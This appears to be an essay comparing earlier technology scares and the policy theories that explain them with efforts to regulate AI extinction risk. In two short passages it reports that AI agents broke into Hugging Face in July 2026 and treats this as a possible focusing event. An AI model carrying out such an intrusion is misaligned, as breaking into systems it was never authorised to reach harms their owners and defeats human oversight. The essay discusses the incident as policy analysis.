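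Grey goo became famous in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired magazine. He grouped nanomachines with genetic engineering and intelligent robots, and argued that people should give up some lines of research because the products could copy themselves. Joy was an eminent technologist with no obvious reason to exaggerate, much like Hinton 23 years later. No government gave up any research because of his essay.

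Governments were paying for more research. By 2004 the US government was spending about a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology, most of it on new materials and electronics that didn't involve assemblers. Researchers in those fields had good reason to want the public to forget about grey goo.

One of them was Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who had lobbied for the money. He argued that assemblers were impossible because their fingers would also be made of atoms, so too few would fit where a chemical reaction took place, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines didn't need such fingers, and that living cells already build proteins molecule by molecule without them. In their exchange, which a chemistry magazine published in December 2003, Smalley gave his technical objection and complained about bad publicity in the same letter, accusing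 Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

Fear of grey goo also drew plenty of ridicule. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of it, which amused many of their readers. He wrote the following year that he had never used the expression "grey goo", and that the belief in robots that would devour the planet belonged in science fiction.

The British government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to study nanotechnology. In July 2004 they reported finding no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future, and they discussed the subject in an annex. They were much more concerned that loose nanoparticles might be toxic, a risk that researchers could test in a laboratory.

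That summer Drexler changed his position. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that the best way to use molecular machines would be to fix them in place inside a desktop factory, and that such machines couldn't function outside it. He said nobody would have a practical reason to build a replicator that could sustain itself in the wild, so an accident was very unlikely, although someone might still build one on purpose. He told the journal Nature that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

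Argument seems to have done the most to end the debate over "grey goo", since even Drexler, who had made the fear known, came to think that such an accident was improbable. But his argument didn't rule out someone causing it deliberately, and he never accepted that assemblers were impossible. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines could do. After that, people lost interest because nobody built anything close to an assembler, so there was nothing new to report. Ridicule probably hurt Drexler more than it hurt the idea. Critics could use the silliest-sounding part of his book to dismiss the rest, which may be one reason he regretted the name "grey goo".

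### The year-2000 fault

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s and 1970s, so programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 a pension program could calculate the age of a man born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99, which gives 64. A year later it would subtract 35 from 0 and get minus 35.

A few specialists had warned about the Year 2000 computer bug since the 1970s, but managers mostly put off fixing it. By the late 1990s, governments and large companies took it seriously. In 1998 President Bill Clinton appointed an official to coordinate the repairs, and the Senate set up a special committee. Common estimates of the worldwide cost run from $300 billion to $600 billion. On 1 January 2000 the lights stayed on and planes kept flying, and many people decided that the bug had been a false alarm, or even a swindle by computer consultants.

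The fault was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocery, Produce Palace, sued over tills that crashed whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer that nobody had properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for almost five months in 2000. As a result, 154 women got the wrong result from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome, and four of those told that their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition. Many unrepaired computers would probably have failed in the same way, producing wrong numbers that nobody noticed for months rather than causing explosions.

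It is less clear that the repairs were worth their cost. Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005, partly from comparisons like these, that most organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

The computer scientist Martyn Thomas, who had run repair projects for a large consultancy, says his teams found faults that would have caused serious trouble. He had earned money from the alarm, but there are other reasons to doubt the comparison between countries. Many of the countries that spent little used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. They also relied less on old computers, and because they started late, they could use what others had learned.

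The evidence best supports a verdict somewhere between the two. Banks and telephone companies could not reasonably have waited for their central systems to fail, because the errors would have spread to everyone who used them, but a small firm that paid a consultant to inspect its photocopier probably wasted its money.

### What separated the three, and does AI have it?

Asteroids had five advantages that grey goo mostly lacked.

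| | Asteroid impact | Grey goo | Year-2000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observed event | A comet hitting Jupiter | None | Small failures before 2000 |
| A measurable risk | Yes, from craters and counts of asteroids | No | Yes, by setting a computer's clock forward |
| A cheap first step | Looking through telescopes | Voluntary design rules for machines that didn't exist | Checking the most important computers |
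| Someone whose job it was | NASA | Nobody | Each organisation, for its own computers |
| An industry that gains from denial | None | Researchers who depended on funding | None |

Three cases are too few to show which of these matters most, especially since asteroids had all five and grey goo had almost none. But each can be compared with AI.

The comet let people see what astronomers feared happen to an uninhabited planet. Nobody can watch a superintelligence being built at a similarly safe distance. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that was a much smaller event of a different kind. A sceptic can accept that it happened and still reject the further argument needed to link it to extinction.

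AI fares worst on measurement. Morrison, Harris and colleagues (2003), in *Dealing with the Impact Hazard*, stress that asteroid impacts, unlike most rare disasters, can be predicted decades ahead once astronomers have found the asteroid. In February 2025, NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, but more observations brought it down to 0.0004% by the end of the month. Nobody can correct Hubinger's 10% this way, because people don't agree on what observation should change it.

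The asteroid search was a nearly perfect first step because it was cheap, required nobody to stop doing anything, and reduced the uncertainty about the danger itself. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 874 asteroids over a kilometre wide and thought that about 50 were left. Outside inspections of AI companies would also be fairly cheap, but their results would not stay useful for as long. Astronomers can rule out an impact from a particular asteroid for the next century, whereas one AI model's passing test results are weak evidence about the safety of a more powerful model released six months later.

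NASA took responsibility for the asteroid problem reluctantly, but that responsibility meant it kept counting asteroids after the films about them had left cinemas. Some governments have bodies that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but the companies still decide what to build.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to money. No company earns anything by letting an asteroid approach, and weapons designers and telescope builders gained from the alarm. AI companies could lose a great deal if governments slowed them down, and they can pay for lobbying against it. Yet some of the loudest warnings come from the people who run these companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Astronomers had to show that they weren't exaggerating the danger as a way to get a new telescope, while Amodei also has to explain why he is building the technology he warns about.

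AI risk has nevertheless become fairly respectable without most of these advantages. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, although nobody could measure that risk and no AI agent had yet broken into a company on its own. They could do so largely because ChatGPT had made the technology feel real and the people who had built it were worried. The five advantages may therefore matter less for becoming respectable than for getting steady funding afterwards. Even work on asteroids did not get a budget of $20 million a year until 20 years after the Spaceguard report. If those who expect superintelligence within a few years are right, there isn't time for a similar delay with AI.

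The year-2000 computer bug suggests that people who warn about AI may be discredited even if their warnings work. If governments take precautions and nobody dies, critics could say that nobody would have died anyway. In January 2000, economists could compare Britain with Italy, which had taken fewer precautions. But a precaution against extinction has to work everywhere, so there would be no unprotected country for comparison.

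## How does public attention turn into policy?

In 2010, when the White House needed an asteroid for astronauts to visit, astronomers already had a search that it could fund. The political scientist John Kingdon had described the same pattern in 1984. He and several later researchers tried to explain why most problems that people worry about never lead to a law, while a few suddenly do. Officials usually have several ideas for dealing with a problem, so getting them to discuss it isn't enough. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a separate step, in which officials choose one of these ideas and make it public policy.

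### The policy window

Kingdon based his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on 247 interviews, held between 1976 and 1979, with people who worked on health and transport in and around the US federal government. He concluded that policy depends on three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, perhaps because of an accident or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists such as civil servants, academics and lobbyists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window is a short period when the three coincide and a law can pass. Even then, someone has to persuade officials that a particular proposal solves the problem they are worried about.

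One of Kingdon's cases began in 1970, when Richard Nixon's government was looking for an answer to the rising cost of public health insurance. Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minnesota, had been promoting medical groups that charge each patient a fixed fee in advance and so have a reason to keep people healthy. He met officials in Washington and called the groups "health maintenance organizations". Nixon, who wanted an alternative to the Democrats' plans for national insurance, took up the idea, and Congress passed a law in 1973, though no popular movement had asked for it.

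Kingdon found that news coverage mattered less than one might expect. His interviewees treated the media as important in only about a quarter of interviews, far less often than they did interest groups. He thought reporters moved on too quickly and mostly covered what officials were already doing. So even if newspapers can make voters think about an issue, as McCombs and Shaw argued, officials may not act on it.

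Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that advocates may need to prepare solutions before officials become interested, since attention often moves to another problem before anyone can design a solution. Most opportunities to change policy pass unused. A senator who wants to act in the week after an AI accident will look for a bill that somebody has already drafted, which may have been written to address a different danger.

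Kingdon's account explains past laws better than it predicts new ones, because once a law has passed, one can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and political conditions that fit the account. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say it was designed for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI fits that description, so a break-in by AI agents can open a window for a law on computer security without improving the chances of a law on superintelligence.

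### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones thought that studying single issues over a few years had misled political scientists. In their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability*, they followed several issues, including nuclear power, smoking and car safety, for decades. They found long periods of stability and occasional bursts of rapid change.

Baumgartner and Jones explained the stability by a "policy monopoly", a small group of officials, companies and experts who control a subject and share a favourable view of it. In the 1950s, an agency and a friendly committee of Congress controlled American nuclear power. The agency both promoted and regulated the industry, and most people associated nuclear power with cheap energy. Critics can break a monopoly by changing how people see the subject and by taking it to a court, another committee or a state government that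 the monopoly doesn't control. Baumgartner and Jones classified magazine articles by tone and counted congressional hearings. Coverage of nuclear power had turned mostly negative years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so the accident can't have started the change.

In a later book, Baumgartner and Jones write that most of the action against tobacco companies came from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied. An industry with many allies in Congress may have fewer in state governments.

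Policy changes in bursts partly because Congress can consider only a few subjects at a time. Suppose the evidence against an old rule grows by one unit a year, and Congress acts only when the total reaches five. An observer would see no change for four years and then a large reform in the fifth, even though the evidence had grown steadily. A campaigner who gave up after the fourth year would wrongly conclude that she had achieved nothing.

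*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) points out that large changes are always happening somewhere in American policy, even though most subjects are quiet at any given time. The federal budget fits this pattern. Most items change very little from one year to the next, but huge increases and cuts are more common than they would be if changes followed a bell curve. This is good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but it doesn't show which subject will jump next. Many campaigns wait for a jump that never comes.

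### What a disaster can do

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a danger. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the best-known study of such events, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It used testimony to Congress as one measure of official attention.

Birkland's model explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, although both kill people and destroy homes. Seismologists and engineers already had a national programme for reducing earthquake damage, and they used each new earthquake to argue for safer buildings, which gave Congress more to discuss than the cost of repairs. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so testimony about them dealt mainly with relief for victims. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's book summarise the difference as more "politics"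 in earthquakes than in hurricanes.

Oil spills and nuclear accidents also differ in how visible their damage is. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, people could see dead birds and black beaches, and Congress passed an oil pollution law the next year after more than a decade of deadlock. Three Mile Island left almost no visible damage. The industry could argue that the safety systems had worked, while its opponents argued that the country had narrowly escaped a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is closer to Three Mile Island, because how important it seems depends on what people think more capable AI agents would do.

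Birkland later became less confident that disasters teach officials anything. In a subsequent paper, he called his original theory "rather mechanistic" because it suggested that an event leads officials to learn more about the problem behind it. Officials may instead learn which measure will satisfy reporters. He also thought Kingdon had defined focusing events too broadly, and preferred to keep the term for sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda. The break-in barely meets that standard, since inflation was still Americans' top issue three months later.

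### Why companies prefer quiet

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper (2011) examined why businesses so often get the rules they want by studying hostile takeover law in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against the wishes of its managers, who may lose their jobs. The stakes are high for workers too, but voters seldom pay attention to takeover law, and parties in these countries mostly left it alone. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whether those rules made takeovers easier or harder.

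Culpepper attributes this less to managers' campaign donations than to their lobbying and to the deference of legislators, who assumed that managers understood the subject better. AI companies are in an even stronger position, because a legislator can hire a lawyer to explain takeovers, but the people who know the most about a new AI model work for the company that built it.

Culpepper's contrasting case was executive pay, which angers voters and so gives politicians a reason to overrule managers. Culpepper sums up the book by writing that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", which is a claim about salience rather than concern.

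The takeover study covers only four countries and one kind of rule, and it doesn't explain why an issue becomes salient. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a special issue of *Politics & Society* on that question, argues that people create salience and that it isn't a fixed property of a subject. Companies can therefore try to keep a subject dull, for example by moving it to a technical committee, and campaigners can try to make it exciting. In the same issue, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, concluded that quiet lobbying had survived a decade of populism.

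### How a new law can reduce demand for the next one

A law can make people less interested in the danger it deals with. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, explains this with a simple equation:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it already has, and R = P* − P is how much more it wants. People behave like a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is warm enough. R can fall because people come to want less (P* falls) or because the government has done more (P rises). The change in R is therefore ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP.

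In this example, where all the numbers are invented, there are 100 voters and the strictness of AI law is measured from 0 to 10. Congress passes a new law that raises it from 2 to 4.

| Strictness preferred | Voters | Opinion of the old law (2) | Opinion of the new law (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Too strict | Too strict |
| 3 | 25 | Too weak | Too strict |
| 5 | 55 | Too weak | Too weak |

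The median voter prefers 5, so R falls from 3 to 1. In a poll, 80 voters called the old law too weak and 20 called it too strict, so net support for more regulation was +60. Under the new law the figures are 55 and 45, and net support is +10. A newspaper might report that fear of AI had collapsed, although nobody has become less afraid and the danger has not changed. If news reports led people to believe that the new law stood at 5, stricter than it is, the 55 voters who still call it too weak would be satisfied.

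Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about public spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured net support for more spending as the share of people who said the government was spending too little minus the share who said it was spending too much. When Congress raised defence funding by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points, allowing for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union. His equation also implied that funding had to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep net support from rising. These figures are approximate because the equation rests on only 15 years of data.

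The response to social spending was much weaker, at 0.18 points for each 1%. People reacted to the total for health, education, welfare, cities and the environment, but generally not to changes in the separate programmes, probably because the news seldom reported those. AI law is at least as hard to follow. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien explained in the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that news coverage gives the public a good signal of which way policy is moving. But people can know the direction without knowing whether a law is strong enough, so a weak AI law with a signing ceremony could reduce demand more than a strong one that nobody hears about.

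Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model describes issues on which the parties disagree, and that opinion moves differently on other issues. If AI becomes a partisan issue, as it began to in autumn 2026, the model should fit it better.

### Do majorities get what they want?

These accounts matter more because politicians don't simply do what most people want. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, found 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' answers to a repeated poll question had changed significantly. Policy also changed in 231 of them, and in 153 of those, or 66%, it moved in the same direction as opinion. That rate is clearly above the 50% expected by chance, but the 153 cases are only 43% of all 357, because policy often didn't change at all.

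Policy followed opinion more often when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro treated an issue as salient if few people answered "don't know". Extinction risk might count as salient by that measure, since about 85% of the people Public First polled in September 2026 gave some estimate of it, but that doesn't mean they would vote on it.

Opinion usually changed before policy did, which suggests that it was often a cause. But politicians can also persuade the public before passing a law they already wanted. *What Moves Public Opinion?*, a later study of television news by Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, found that experts and news commentators strongly affected which policies people wanted, while interest groups tended to turn people against the positions the groups supported. This suggests that an expert like Hinton may be better placed than a campaign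 group to win public support.

Later research found less agreement between policy and public opinion. *Polling and Democracy* (Newport, Shapiro and colleagues, 2013) reviewed this research for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The political scientist Alan Monroe found that policy matched majority opinion in nearly two-thirds of cases in the 1960s and 1970s, but that this fell to 55% by the early 1990s and 53% by the end of that decade. A study of Ronald Reagan's presidency found a match on 54% of policies, but on nearly 75% of domestic policies that were highly salient and very popular. These figures may be too high, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news.

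The most pessimistic result comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who in 2014 examined 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what affluent Americans and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the average citizen's wishes made almost no difference. When 80% of the public wanted a change, the same share of Americans that wants the government to keep AI under human control, it happened only about 43% of the time.

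Other researchers objected that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about nine-tenths of those proposals, so ordinary people often got what they wanted. On the rest, the rich won only slightly more than half the time. That weakens the claim that the rich rule, but not the finding about organised groups. Groups also find it easier to block a change than to win one, because a committee, either chamber or the president can stop a bill. This gives companies that oppose regulation an advantage over people who want an AI law, who must win at every stage.

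### What to expect for AI extinction risk

These accounts suggest how policy usually develops when many people fear a danger but few vote on it, experts disagree about it, and a powerful industry would bear the cost of preventing it. Most of the time, officials either do nothing or write rules with a great deal of help from the companies. After an accident or a panic, legislators pass something that is already drafted and that most experts can accept. Reporting requirements and safety tests meet that condition much more easily than a ban. Once the law has passed, demand for a stricter one falls, and officials and companies settle the details after press coverage has faded.

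Some events would count against this prediction. If Congress imposed a strict limit on AI over the industry's objections, in a year when AI drew little public attention, Culpepper would have been wrong about the power of quiet lobbying. If demand for regulation kept growing after a major, well-publicised law, even though AI had not become more frightening, the thermostat would be a poor model of opinion on AI.

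AI also differs from the cases behind these theories in ways that could make stronger laws possible. The managers in Culpepper's study mostly wanted the same thing within each country, but AI executives disagree in public, and Amodei has asked for a legal speed limit. Legislators can therefore turn to someone in the industry to explain why its objections are mistaken. The danger may also grow or shrink quickly as new models appear, whereas the thermostat model works best when the public's preferred level of policy changes slowly.

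Data centres made AI a prominent political issue in the midterms, but for reasons that had little to do with extinction. Public attention weakens business influence over the particular rules that voters are angry about. A governor can respond to anger about data centres by halting construction permits, while companies can still quietly influence the rules for testing their models.

### What remains afterwards

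The thermostat model and the theory of sudden change seem to contradict each other, since the thermostat model describes steady adjustment and the theory of sudden change describes years without any. Part of the explanation is that Wlezien studied budgets, which Congress has to decide every year. No one has to vote on superintelligence every year, so pressure for a law can build for a long time without any response.

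The accounts disagree more seriously about the lasting effects of a burst of attention. In Downs's issue-attention cycle, interest fades but some of the organisations it created keep working. Baumgartner and Jones go further, arguing that short waves of public interest often create agencies that shape policy for decades. The political scientist Murray Edelman was much more pessimistic. He argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that many laws mainly reassure the public, which then stops paying attention, while organised groups get the practical benefits. The thermostat model makes his argument more plausible, because a reassured public does ask for less.

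Eric Patashnik's 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* suggests that both sides are right about different laws. The United States stopped setting air fares in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set them. New airlines and business plans came to depend on the change, so reversing it would have been very difficult. In 1986 Congress removed many special tax breaks, but it left the same committees in charge and exposed to the same lobbyists. Over the following years, it restored many tax breaks.

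For AI, then, the wording of a law may matter less than who would defend it five years later. An inspectorate with a secure budget and the right to enter laboratories would employ people whose careers depended on continuing the inspections. A company's voluntary promise has no such defenders once voters have forgotten it. But an institution can last without protecting anyone. The American agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power survived for 28 years, and for most of that time it helped to keep the industry's critics out of policymaking.

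## What did earlier alarms about technology do to policy?

The Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power, also built the country's nuclear weapons. In 1954 it tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was nearly twice as powerful as expected. Radioactive ash fell on a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away, the crew fell ill, and one of them died. The commission denied that its tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

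This treaty and later action on missiles, genetic engineering and the ozone layer all followed loud alarms, but governments also had other reasons to act each time. People who hope that fear of AI will change policy can point to these cases.

### Fallout and the test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr and Montford, 2003). The fallout frightened people because it got into their food. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive metal that collects in bones, began to turn up in American wheat and milk. A campaign group called SANE ran an advertisement that showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, looking anxiously at a little girl. According to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984),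 64% of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, a far larger share than has ever named AI.

Americans wanted a ban that bound both sides. In April 1957, 64% told Gallup that the United States should stop testing if every other country did. A year later, Gallup's question didn't mention other countries, and only 28% said the United States should stop. *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers) reports both figures and notes that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, between the two polls. Sputnik probably changed some minds, but the new wording could account for most of the drop. The pollster Louis Harris found much the same attitude in July 1963. In *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963), 82% approved of President Kennedy's decision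 to resume testing after the Soviets did. Only 10% gave less fallout as their reason for wanting a ban.

Kennedy had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. He feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his advisers hoped a treaty would isolate China, which was about to build a nuclear weapon. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had scared both the American and Soviet governments. But public opinion, especially abroad, had bothered American leaders from the beginning. In 1954 President Eisenhower complained in a private meeting that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

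Fear of fallout best explains which tests the treaty banned. To enforce a complete ban, inspectors would have had to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six inspections a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. Other countries could detect tests in the air from a distance, without inspectors. In 1959 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission had suggested banning those tests and continuing underground. So the negotiators of 1963 already had a proposal that would end most of the fallout and let the weapons laboratories keep working. The military chiefs accepted it on condition that underground testing continued, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

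One campaigner, Norman Cousins, also influenced events directly. Wittner recounts in *Looking Back* that Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and persuaded Kennedy to give the conciliatory speech that restarted the talks. Cousins could do this because both leaders already wanted an agreement and trusted him, so his success is weak evidence about what a campaigner could achieve with leaders who didn't.

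After the treaty, public attention collapsed. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell to 16% by 1965, and a student peace group that had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conferences disbanded when only 25 came. Yet Boyer points out that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. The earlier period included a pause of nearly three years, which exaggerates the increase, but the arms race certainly hadn't stopped. He thinks people lost interest because treaties gave an impression of progress, because nobody could see underground tests, and because nuclear strategy had become too technical for outsiders to follow. The thermostat model would predict this loss of interest if voters judged the danger by the fallout.

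The treaty was still worth having. A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests had caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. But the treaty mainly dealt with fallout, which people could find in their milk, and did much less about nuclear war. A complete ban was far harder to get. The Senate rejected one in 1999, although Moore reported in *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle* that most Americans liked the idea. The Pew Research Center found that only about half of Americans had heard of the vote.

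### The Freeze, a film and a treaty

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s. President Reagan was enlarging the nuclear arsenal, and one of his defence officials said that everyone would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed a "freeze", in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%.

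The White House sent officials around the country to argue against the nuclear freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, the Senate rejected one, and in 1984 Reagan easily beat an opponent who supported the idea. Although the campaign was popular, the American and Soviet governments never negotiated a freeze.

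On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, and *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. Campaigners hoped the film would win converts and conservatives feared it would cause hysteria, but hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls. One poll found no change in support for a nuclear freeze, and another found that support for Reagan's nuclear policies had risen.

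The film seems to have affected how people felt more than which policies they wanted. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more on their minds and more of them intended to do something to prevent it, but they had less faith that anything they did would help. This only partly fits Witte's theory that people who feel helpless avoid a frightening subject.

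People who hadn't seen the film changed too. The publicity around it may have affected them, but so may other news, such as the Soviet Union walking out of talks on missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast. A survey without a comparison group can't separate the two effects.

Reagan had watched the film in October. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, credits the broadcast and its aftermath with making the world safer, and cites among his evidence Reagan's remark that the film left him "greatly depressed". Reagan (1983), in *Diary Entry*, did write this, but he went on to conclude that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, a view he already held. Overpeck found no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

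Scientists raised the possibility of extinction. Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in a Sunday newspaper magazine that nuclear war could freeze the Earth. In Science that December, he and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and, in their main scenario, lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C within weeks. In the same issue, a group of biologists wrote that they couldn't rule out human extinction. In 1986 two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, used a better model, found much less cooling and judged an apocalyptic outcome very unlikely. Recent models again predict years of failed harvests and a widespread famine that would kill most people, though the species would survive.

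Disarmament campaigners and the US Defense Department both used "nuclear winter" as a new argument for what they already wanted. Campaigners saw a reason to disarm, while the department told Congress in 1985 that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader that year, said in 2000 that the research had been a great stimulus to him to act, but he was speaking long after the event and the claim reflected well on him.

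In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles, nearly 2,700 in all. Reagan had proposed something similar in November 1981, when huge crowds in Western Europe were protesting against plans to install new American missiles there. In Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, a senior arms control official of the time says the administration expected the Soviets to refuse, which would let it install the missiles while looking reasonable. Other officials deny this but agree that the protests prompted the proposal.

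The American missiles arrived on schedule at the end of 1983, and the press soon lost interest in the freeze. The negotiations succeeded only after February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped demanding that the deal also limit Reagan's missile defence programme. He called the concession a response to world opinion, according to notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership. By then Reagan could hardly reject his own proposal. George Shultz, his secretary of state, thought backing out would be "political dynamite".

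Wittner, a historian who sympathises with the movement, concludes that popular pressure brought about the treaty, but the dates don't fit this very well. The treaty came after the Soviet leadership had changed and the protests had mostly ended. Gorbachev's remark is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a leader who makes a concession has good reason to present it to his colleagues as clever publicity. Reagan himself disliked nuclear weapons more than his advisers did. At a Wilson Center event on Wittner's work, one commentator called the movement only one of several important influences on policy.

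George Bush, Reagan's vice-president, credited only American military strength, but Gorbachev and his advisers denied that it had intimidated them. The best evidence for the protesters' influence is the 1981 proposal. They got a hostile government to make the offer publicly, perhaps insincerely, and six years later that government had to honor it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

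### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a fairly easy way to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Many laboratories would soon be able to do the same.

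In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried them most. These would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or added DNA from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Some participants resisted any rules until lawyers explained the possible legal consequences if an experiment hurt somebody. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the American research, issued guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

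When Tegmark's institute asked for a pause in 2023, no leading AI company agreed to one. Berg's group had several advantages. They were asking people to give up a few kinds of experiment, including some they would have done themselves, rather than to stop work on an industry's main product. They knew most of the other people who could do the experiments, and a single agency could cut off funding to most Americans who ignored them. No big company was using the technique yet, since Genentech, the first to do so, hadn't been founded.

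Ordinary people had little say until the summer of 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier work. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council asked for a halt and appointed a board of local residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer but no one who worked with recombinant DNA. After months of hearings, the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The residents had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, although Berg's colleagues had feared public hysteria. Members of Congress also introduced more than a dozen bills, which many scientists lobbied against, and none passed.

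The National Institutes of Health began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt. Some biologists felt they had made fools of themselves. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but soon said publicly that he regretted it.

The relaxation shows that the original rules were stricter than necessary, but not that they were a mistake in 1976, because the reassuring evidence came later. Researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. Other specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain couldn't start an epidemic even with added genes.

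The historian Susan Wright argues, less charitably, that scientific competition and commercial pressure did more than the evidence to loosen the rules on recombinant DNA. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a former biological weapons laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene, because the American rules required strict containment. Its rivals, who worked with Genentech, used artificial DNA that the rules didn't cover, and produced human insulin first. Scientists in the Harvard team's position would want weaker rules. But the technique has since spread to thousands of laboratories without causing any known epidemic, so even if self-interest drove the change, loosening the rules seems to have been roughly right.

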